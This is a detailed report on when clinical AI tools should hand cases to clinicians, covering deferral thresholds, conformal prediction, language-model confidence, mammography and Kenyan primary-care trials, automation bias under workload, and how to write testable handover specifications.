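| Situation | X-rays read | Missed unread | Missed by clinicians | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, threshold 0.56% | 4,000 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
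| Overload, threshold kept at 0.56% | 4,000 | 6 | 90 | 96 |
| Overload, threshold raised to 1.43% | 2,000 | 26 | 84 | 110 |
| Threshold 1.43%, and the lighter load restores *m* to 0.1 | 2,000 | 26 | 28 | 54 |

Raising the threshold during the overload saves 2,000 readings and causes 14 more missed findings. By the hospital's own prices this is worthwhile, because the readings would have cost 20,000 and the misses cost 14,000, but patients might disagree.

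The last row complicates the objection. The formula treats *R* and *m* as fixed, but both depend partly on how many cases the hospital hands over. If halving the number of cases handed over gives clinicians enough time to read properly, total misses fall from 96 to 54, so handing over fewer cases is safer. Recalculating the formula with the values for this lighter workload would lower the threshold again, and the queue would grow back. A hospital therefore has to choose the threshold and the workload together.

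False alarms raise the normal threshold. If clinicians wrongly suspected disease in 5% of healthy patients and each mistake cost 20, a reading would effectively cost about 6 instead of 5, and the threshold would be about 0.67%.

Thresholds this low also require good calibration where there is the least evidence. If the true risk in the first group were 0.6% instead of 0.1%, the AI would miss 36 findings a month, but the hospital would still calculate 6 until a clinician re-read a sample.

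### A fixed cap on misses

The alternative is to set the number of misses the service will accept and keep to it however busy the service gets. DERM's default threshold works roughly this way, since its target for melanomas stays the same whatever the state of the dermatology clinic. In the X-ray example, a cap of ten missed findings a month among unread X-rays would let the AI settle the first group but never the second. Overload would then create a measurable backlog instead of extra missed findings that managers can't count.

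A backlog harms patients too, and a cap on unread cases does not limit clinicians' own errors. The second row of the table meets the cap of ten, but 96 patients have findings missed. A cap of 40 on all missed findings would be stricter. Only the first row would meet it, so an overloaded hospital would have to find more readers or screen less.

A sensible compromise is to use the formula once, at normal staffing, to set the threshold, and to bar automatic increases after that. If managers believe a shorter queue would reduce total misses, a named person can raise the threshold for a stated period and be accountable for the decision.

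### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can keep a cap on missed findings even if the AI's scores are badly calibrated as probabilities. Suppose the hospital has 500 past X-rays with a confirmed finding and wants the AI to clear no more than 5% of such cases. It sorts the 500 by score, finds the 25th lowest, and hands over every new X-ray that scores at least as high. The chance that the next X-ray with a finding scores below that line is at most 25 in 501, just under 5%. This assumes that the new X-rays come from the same mix of patients and machines as the old ones.

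In its usual form, the method produces a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The software might return "normal" alone for one patient and "normal or pneumonia" for another, and the hospital would hand over any case with more than one label. Where disease is rare, this guarantee is as easy to meet as DERM's 99.5%. In the invented example, software that returned "normal" for every patient would satisfy a 95% guarantee and miss all 306 findings. The hospital has to apply the guarantee separately to patients with findings, as in the calculation with 500 X-rays.

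*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) groups conformal prediction with Chow's rule as methods that take the model's probability as given, and notes that medicine often lacks a calibrated probability. This is a little harsh on conformal prediction, because its guarantee holds even when the scores are bad. Bad scores do make it less efficient, and a score that barely separates sick patients from healthy ones forces the hospital to hand nearly all of them over to clinicians.

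The guarantee fails when patients or equipment change, as they did between 2016 and 2023 in London. It is also an average, so an overall miss rate of 5% could hide a rate of 15% in a small group of patients. With a 1% cap on the miss rate, the AI cannot clear anyone until there are at least 99 past patients with the confirmed finding, which is a lot for a rare disease.

### Why a language model's stated confidence is a weak trigger

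Language models answer in text and do not automatically give a probability for a diagnosis. A health system could ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and hand over any case below a cut-off, but this works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 medical exam questions. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 5.4 percentage points. With gaps this small, any cut-off would hand over right answers nearly as often as wrong ones.

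Some newer models match their confidence to their accuracy more closely. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions across 20 specialties. Stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and by 13 for GPT-4o. The average gap ranged from 4 points in dermatology to 14 in social and preventive medicine, so a confidence cut-off that suits dermatology could be far too lax elsewhere.

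Good calibration is not enough for choosing which cases to hand over, however. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 questions and offered "insufficient information" in its place. GPT-5 had been well calibrated on the original questions but abstained on only 19% of the altered ones. The test is somewhat unfair, because each question still contained all its clinical details and the model had no way to answer "none of these". GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% on 19% of the altered questions, so a rule handing over all answers at or below that cut-off would have caught roughly three-quarters of its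 wrong answers. A numerical cut-off set by the hospital would thus have done better than leaving the model to abstain, though it would presumably also hand over many correct answers to ordinary questions.

Extra training and requests for explanations have not reliably made a model's confidence a good guide to whether its answer is right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two small models to report better-calibrated confidence about medical images, but on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, their reported confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), higher confidence went with lower accuracy, and asking the models to explain themselves did not help.

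The probability that a model internally assigns to its chosen answer is a better signal than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found it more reliable in every model tested, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. Tang and Chen trained a model to return a probability for each item on a fixed list of options instead of writing text. This reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten with similar accuracy, but they tested at most 200 cases per type of task and do not consider the system ready for clinical use.

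Both approaches work best with a fixed list of answers, which a tool that drafts letters or chats with patients does not have. For these tools, a rule based on content, such as sending every proposed change of medicine to a clinician, is safer because it does not depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The studies above used models from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital that still wants a confidence trigger should test the version it intends to buy.

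### Sorting by score in breast screening

Two large studies have tested score-based sorting in public breast screening programmes, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

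Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women.

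| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the statistical uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The trial is good evidence for using one reader instead of two when the score is low. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, it provides no evidence for removing the radiologist altogether.

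Germany's PRAIM study came closer to addressing that question. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

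The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it to read the "normal" examinations, then switched to their usual software for the rest. After correcting for this statistically, the researchers estimated that detection was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7, with a similar recall rate. These results depend a good deal on the correction. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI compared with 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls.

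Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that tag. Radiologists who did not use the AI viewer found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were self-selected, so this may be chance. But radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag, and could have missed some cancers by looking more quickly. The calculation counts only cancers that somebody found. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear later as interval cancers, and the researchers expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count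 them.

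## How workload changes the way clinicians check AI

A deferral point protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Experiments show that wrong AI output misleads many clinicians, including experienced ones. There is much less evidence that a heavy workload makes this worse, because most of the experiments did not vary workload.

### Five ways checking can fail

Automation bias can affect a rested clinician with only one case to consider. Clinicians who see a wrong answer from the software are expected to do worse than those who see no answer. Clinicians are also expected to miss problems when the software flags none.

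Vigilance falls because errors are rare. In the earlier example, about one in 130 of DERM's benign results was a missed cancer. A second reader who checked 30 benign results a week would come across a missed cancer about once a month, and might never hear about the ones they failed to catch. Careful checking would rarely seem to make a difference. By this mechanism, checking should get worse as the software improves, even in a quiet clinic.

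When too many warnings are false or trivial, clinicians develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss all of them, so they will probably respond less often to correct warnings as the total number rises. A rising override rate could therefore mean either that clinicians are checking more carefully or that they have stopped reading the warnings.

Time pressure shortens each check, so clinicians are likely to make more errors in busy sessions and fewer once the queue clears. It is less certain that hurried people also rely more on the software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation in which time limits increased reliance in some experiments and reduced it in others.

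Clinicians who rely on the software get less practice and gradually lose skill over months. They should then perform worse when the software is switched off, and a shorter queue would not quickly restore their skill.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

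| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap comes from the right suggestions helping clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on deferral messages did include clinicians working alone, and wrong predictions reduced accuracy much less in that experiment.

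*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, found that the AI's false alarms influenced experienced readers less. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

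Each of those percentages is based on only 30 readings. The result may also apply only to false alarms, because an expert can examine a spot that the software has marked, but a wrong "normal" doesn't show the reader where to look. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from earlier research that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. DERM's benign labels and ChestLink's normal reports may be among these harder-to-verify outputs.

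Doctors trained in AI still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they chose. The researchers gave half of the doctors access to error-free suggestions, and for the other half they inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

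Both groups in the trial had AI, so the gap between them shows the effect of bad advice compared with good, rather than the effect of exposure to AI, as the newsletter has it. The raw gap is about 12 points, and the newsletter's figure of 14 may be adjusted. If the errors did not lower performance on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered it by about 23 points on the three with flawed advice.

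Junior staff may have the most to gain and the most to lose from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. When a busy service has its most junior doctors check AI output, it relies on the people whom wrong output misleads most easily.

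None of these experiments varied the time available or the number of cases, so they did not test whether workload increases automation bias. It could plausibly do so because a hurried clinician can verify less.

### Flawed drafts of messages to patients

Researchers and journalists often connect AI-drafted messages with overload because doctors use the drafts to get through a full inbox. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

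Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

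Between 65% and 75% of doctors left an error in the draft, while 35% to 45% changed nothing, so many must have edited the draft and still missed the mistake. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a doctor checked the facts. The simulation did not compare a full inbox with an empty one, so it can't show that workload caused the misses.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots have so far used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This differs from Biro's result but does not necessarily contradict it, because doctors in a pilot can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply. Many of the edits may also have only shortened the drafts, which tend to be longer than clinicians' own messages.

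Careful editing also takes time. The pilots did not consistently save clinicians time, although many felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. A practice that had counted on saving time would then have more work than planned, and the easiest way to recover the time would be to check drafts less.

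### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues directly varied how much time people had. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. This estimate matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Participants judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

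The AI was a working model that made real mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one common genetic test.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
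| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers that participants changed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI helped on average, with or without the countdown. Participants under time pressure moved further towards its estimate, a difference larger than chance would easily explain. Wrong advice overturned correct answers no more often under the countdown, but the resulting errors were bigger. That last finding rests on 19 cases in each condition, too few for a firm conclusion.

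Both rates of 19 in 280, about 7%, understate the risk from each wrong output, because the 280 readings include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Averages also don't show how often participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They did so in 67 readings, changing a right answer to a wrong one in 38 and a wrong answer to a right one in 29. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since nobody judged the images a second time without AI.

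An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), apparently analyses the same experiment. Participants generally followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own, but the countdown weakened this pattern. One interpretation is that hurried people stop using their own opinion to judge the advice.

The study grouped participants into four bands by years in the field, from under five to over fifteen. Reliance was 0.06 lower in each successive band, the same size as the rise under the countdown.

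Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than an on-screen countdown. A countdown also does not reproduce the fatigue of a long shift or interruptions such as phone calls. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a short deadline slightly increases reliance on AI, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a long backlog.

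### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day in total. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on the notes clinicians type during a visit. Researchers have studied it from its first version through a randomised trial. They did not vary clinicians' workload, but they studied the tool in use with real patients and queues.

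In the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians said the long answers did not suit a busy practice, so Penda added a one-paragraph format, which became the most popular. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. A check that they have to request will therefore often be missing when they are confident but wrong.

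Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 records from that period. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, most often an unsuitable medicine. Some or all of that advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). But across all the records, clinicians made changes in response to the AI only 38% of the time, even though nearly all of its advice followed local guidelines. The clinicians do not seem to have been good at telling bad advice from good, although some of the harmful advice may have matched what they already planned, and follow-up found that no patient came to harm.

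Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It showed a green tick if it found no problem and a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore. For a serious concern, it showed a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the effort to avoid alert fatigue. An early version produced red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing, and Penda relaxed the rule because following it would have required too big a change in how clinicians took notes. In another early fault, acknowledging one alert could trigger the next.

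A busy clinic can also make the software's advice arrive too late, however attentive the clinicians are. When many clinicians used the software at once, it responded too slowly to be useful until engineers cut the average response time to below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so a warning about a prescription could appear when the patient already had the tablets.

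The rollout ran from late January to mid-April 2025, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software ran silently for clinicians without access so that Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda then improved the tool's reliability, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

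This trend is the opposite of what simple alert fatigue would predict. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts, with the share of visits that started in red falling from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned from the warnings. But the improvement depended on active management and varied between clinicians in ways that an average would have concealed. The most responsive tenth ended with almost no visits left in red, while the least responsive slipped back towards the end.

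Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and pairs of raters agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. This is still the best evidence here that AI can reduce mistakes in a crowded clinic. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that "on any other day" she would have sent home a child with a heart problem, but the tool prompted her and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

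When the tool's final treatment rating was green, the independent doctors still found a treatment error in about a third of visits, so a clinician who took green to mean "safe" would have stopped checking too soon.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The effect did not differ detectably by time of day or day of the week, but these are at best rough proxies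 for workload.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians seem to have relied on the software too little rather than too much. The researchers did not compare clinicians who received many alerts with those who received few, so this result does not prove alert fatigue. It also does not show that clinicians slipped back once the coaching ended, because "left in red" measures visits and the panel assessed single alerts.

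In the Penda studies, clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful advice in 2024 and fully followed only a fifth of the mostly sound warnings in 2025. The tool changed in between, so the figures are not directly comparable. But clinicians in the same clinics can evidently make both errors, accepting harmful advice and failing to follow sound warnings, and a hospital that guards only against automation bias may overlook the second.

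### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

The main evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 60 per 1,000 colonoscopies.

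This fall is what we would expect if doctors had lost skill, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes. The patients might have differed, particularly if doctors chose who would get the AI. Doctors might also have found fewer adenomas because they were doing more procedures a day and were rushed.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse among beginners. Trainees who had learned with AI later did better without it than those with conventional training. The study covered six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the result. AI may teach beginners what to look for and let established doctors grow lazy, but neither study tested this.

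Loss of skill matters for a deferral point because the AI often hands over the cases that are hard for it. If the software breaks down, clinicians also get back all the other cases, which they have had less recent practice reading.

### From the laboratory to a busy service

Participants in experiments see far more errors than most clinicians do. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and 22% of the drafts in Biro's contained a mistake, whereas under 1% of DERM's benign results would be missed cancers. Disease is also more common in test sets. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms that radiologists read came from women with cancer. In the German screening study, six or seven in every 1,000 women had cancer.

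People who keep catching errors have a reason to stay alert, so these experiments probably understate the loss of vigilance in a real service. But participants also know that their mistakes won't harm patients, so they may be less careful than they would be at work. It is unclear from the experiments which effect is larger. The shorter reading times for "normal" mammograms in the German study are consistent with falling vigilance, but they could also reflect a sensible use of radiologists' time.

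The benefits of AI can also shrink outside the laboratory. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials had suggested higher detection with AI, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this effect. In the Penda trial, reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI higher, but their patients did not measurably recover more often.

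A hospital can rely on the main finding that some clinicians who would have been right on their own will follow the software when it is wrong, and that less experienced clinicians will do so more often. The hospital should not copy the percentages into a safety case, because they depend heavily on the task and on how often the software is wrong.

Even the direction of workload's effect is only moderately well supported. The chest X-ray example assumed that overload would raise the share of findings clinicians miss from 10% to 30%. Rosbach's countdown raised the average error without AI by about an eighth, but that measures error in estimation and can't be converted into a rate of missed findings. A hospital that wants a realistic figure has to measure its own clinicians in busy and quiet sessions.

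The same applies to warnings about drug interactions or sepsis. Penda tuned its red alerts for months and coached the people who received them, so its results are a poor guide to how clinicians respond on a ward where several systems send alerts at once. The hospital would learn more by comparing its override rates on shifts with few alerts and shifts with many, and by having someone judge how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

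## Designing the handover and writing the specification

A handover clause is testable if an inspector can pick any case and find out whether the hospital followed it. A hospital that uses AI to help read chest X-rays could write, "A radiologist on the reporting rota opens every X-ray that scores 0.56% or more and signs a report within 24 hours." If it wrote only that "a clinician remains in the loop", nobody could show that it had broken the rule, because the rule fits both a radiologist who studies every image and one who signs a hundred reports without opening them.

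One document can contain both kinds of clause. Utah suspends some of its rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions. If a prescription database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the software must pass the case to a provider licensed in Utah. Anyone with both records can check whether it should have done so. The software must also hand over a case when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", which nobody can check without knowing the thresholds.

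### What the specification must settle

The clauses below are for the chest X-ray department in the earlier example. The times and roles are illustrative.

| Item | Example clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI hands over every X-ray that scores 0.56% or more, every X-ray of a patient under 18 and every image that fails the quality check. |
| Recipient | The duty reporting radiologist, whom the rota names for each session. |
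| Information shown | The whole image, earlier X-rays, the referring doctor's question, the reason for the handoff and any missing data. The AI's suggested finding appears only after the radiologist records an opinion. |
| Time allowed | The radiologist signs the report within 24 hours, or within one hour if the referring doctor marked it urgent. The rota allows 3 minutes per X-ray. |
| Authority to disagree | The radiologist can overrule the AI without anyone's permission and can withdraw a report it has already issued. |
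| No response | After 20 hours, or 40 minutes for an urgent case, the system alerts the duty consultant, who must read the X-ray or reassign it. The AI's result never becomes final by default. |
| AI unavailable | Every X-ray goes to a radiologist, urgent cases first, and the manager calls in readers from the reserve list. |
| Changes | The clinical lead and the Clinical Safety Officer must both sign any change, after reassessing the hazards. |

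A specification can easily define what triggers a handover but omit who receives it. If Doctronic's software cannot match a patient to a prescription, it displays an apology and an email address for technical support. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, but a patient who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets and doesn't think to ask may never reach a clinician.

The clinician also needs to know what information the AI lacked. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office examined whether Doctronic's renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and a State of Utah presentation lists better access to records among the changes to the pilot. The AI's marks can also mislead the clinician. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a radiologist who confirms a lesion that the software marked in one breast, stops searching,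 and misses suspicious specks of calcium in the other. The screen should therefore open on the whole image, without the AI's marks.

The clause on what happens when no clinician replies matters most when the department is busy. If the AI's result became final after 24 hours without a reply, cases handed to clinicians would go unreviewed when the queue was long, but the department would still meet its deadline every time.

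The Doctronic agreement lets the office's director amend the company's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The Utah office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with another company, Nolla Health, requires every party to sign any change. This is slower, but it prevents anyone from moving the deferral point alone. Hospitals could also adopt a standard that the FDA applies to manufacturers. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that a company whose modification affects a critical task may be able to skip new user testing if it has objective evidence that its risk controls still work. A manager who wants to redesign the reading screen should have to produce the same kind of evidence.

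### The staffing calculation

The threshold of 0.56% sent 4,000 of the department's 10,000 monthly X-rays to clinicians. At 3 minutes each, they take 200 hours to read. Suppose the department has 240 hours available and adds category rules that raise the number of handoffs to 6,000, which take 300 hours to read. If the radiologists still finish in 240, each X-ray gets 2.4 minutes. A change that seemed cautious has then cut the time spent on each X-ray by a fifth, though nobody decided to cut it.

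At 3 minutes each, radiologists can read 4,800 X-rays in 240 hours. Over 20 working days, that is 240 a day, but the AI hands over 300, so the queue grows by 60 a day. The department can find another 60 hours, hand over fewer cases, show that 2.4 minutes per X-ray is enough, or let 1,200 X-rays wait. In an outage, all 500 of the day's X-rays would need a radiologist, which is 25 hours of work for a department with 12 hours available.

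A minimum time for each X-ray would be a poor rule, because a reader can satisfy it by leaving the image open, and some images really do take less than 3 minutes. It is better to limit how many cases a reader receives and to state what happens to the rest:

> The rota allows at least 3 minutes for each X-ray, so no reader receives more than 60 in a three-hour session. Readers take urgent cases first, then the rest from highest score to lowest. If 240 or more X-rays are waiting at the end of a day, the duty manager books extra sessions for the next day. If 240 or more are still waiting two days later, the clinical lead postpones non-urgent imaging or sends X-rays to another hospital. Only the medical director may raise the threshold or the session limit, and only in writing and for at most seven days.

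In the example, the department would have to book extra sessions at the end of the fourth day. It should replace the 3 minutes with a figure from timing its own radiologists on a mix of easy and hard cases.

There is little direct evidence on where to set the session limit. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites research by Jacobs and colleagues in which recommendations swayed clinicians' treatment decisions even when the recommendations were poor, and more so when clinicians were under mental load. That supports having a limit, but the figure of 60 rests only on the arithmetic. The limit requires either more radiologists or a longer wait.

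### Showing the AI's opinion second

Asking clinicians to record an opinion before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. But people trusted and liked the system less with these features, which mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thinking. The experiment did not study clinicians at work, so the size of the benefit in a hospital is uncertain.

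Letting clinicians look at the case first may not stop wrong predictions from misleading them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians reviewed each case before the prediction appeared, and wrong predictions still reduced their accuracy. Recording their opinion first makes it harder for clinicians to abandon it without noticing. Hospitals could copy the format used in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which trainee radiologists rated each breast and their own confidence from 1 to 5, then in a later session saw those ratings beside the AI's output and could keep or change them. The researchers caution that this measures how people revise an opinion they are already anchored to. A radiologist who has committed to "normal" may therefore dismiss a correct warning.

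If recording an opinion takes 30 seconds, reading 6,000 X-rays a month takes another 50 hours. The method needs adapting for some tools. Having a GP draft a letter before seeing the AI's draft would defeat the purpose of the tool, but the GP could first enter any changes to the patient's medicines.

### Reasons and uncertainty

A hospital can also require clinicians to give a reason for their decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. The interventions that worked best were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias and cause alert fatigue in doctors.

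Many systems would by default ask for a reason only when the clinician overrides the AI, which makes agreeing quicker. Asking for a reason every time would remove that difference, but at 15 seconds each it would take 25 hours a month, and clinicians would probably start pasting in the same phrase. A reasonable compromise is to ask in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the clinician agrees with the AI.

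Highlighting uncertainty takes almost no time. The software might outline a shadow it could not classify, or state that the image was too dark to assess the left lung. But readers may then check everything else less carefully, as Jabbour's clinicians may have done when they saw a deferral message. The message should therefore state that the AI has not ruled out disease. More explanation is not necessarily better, because *Who Does What?* also cites a finding that explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

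### What a second reader adds

A second reader protects against a wrong first opinion only if the two work separately. In the German screening programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman only if the suspicion remains. This stops one reader from dismissing the other's concern without discussing it, but it takes at least three specialists' time.

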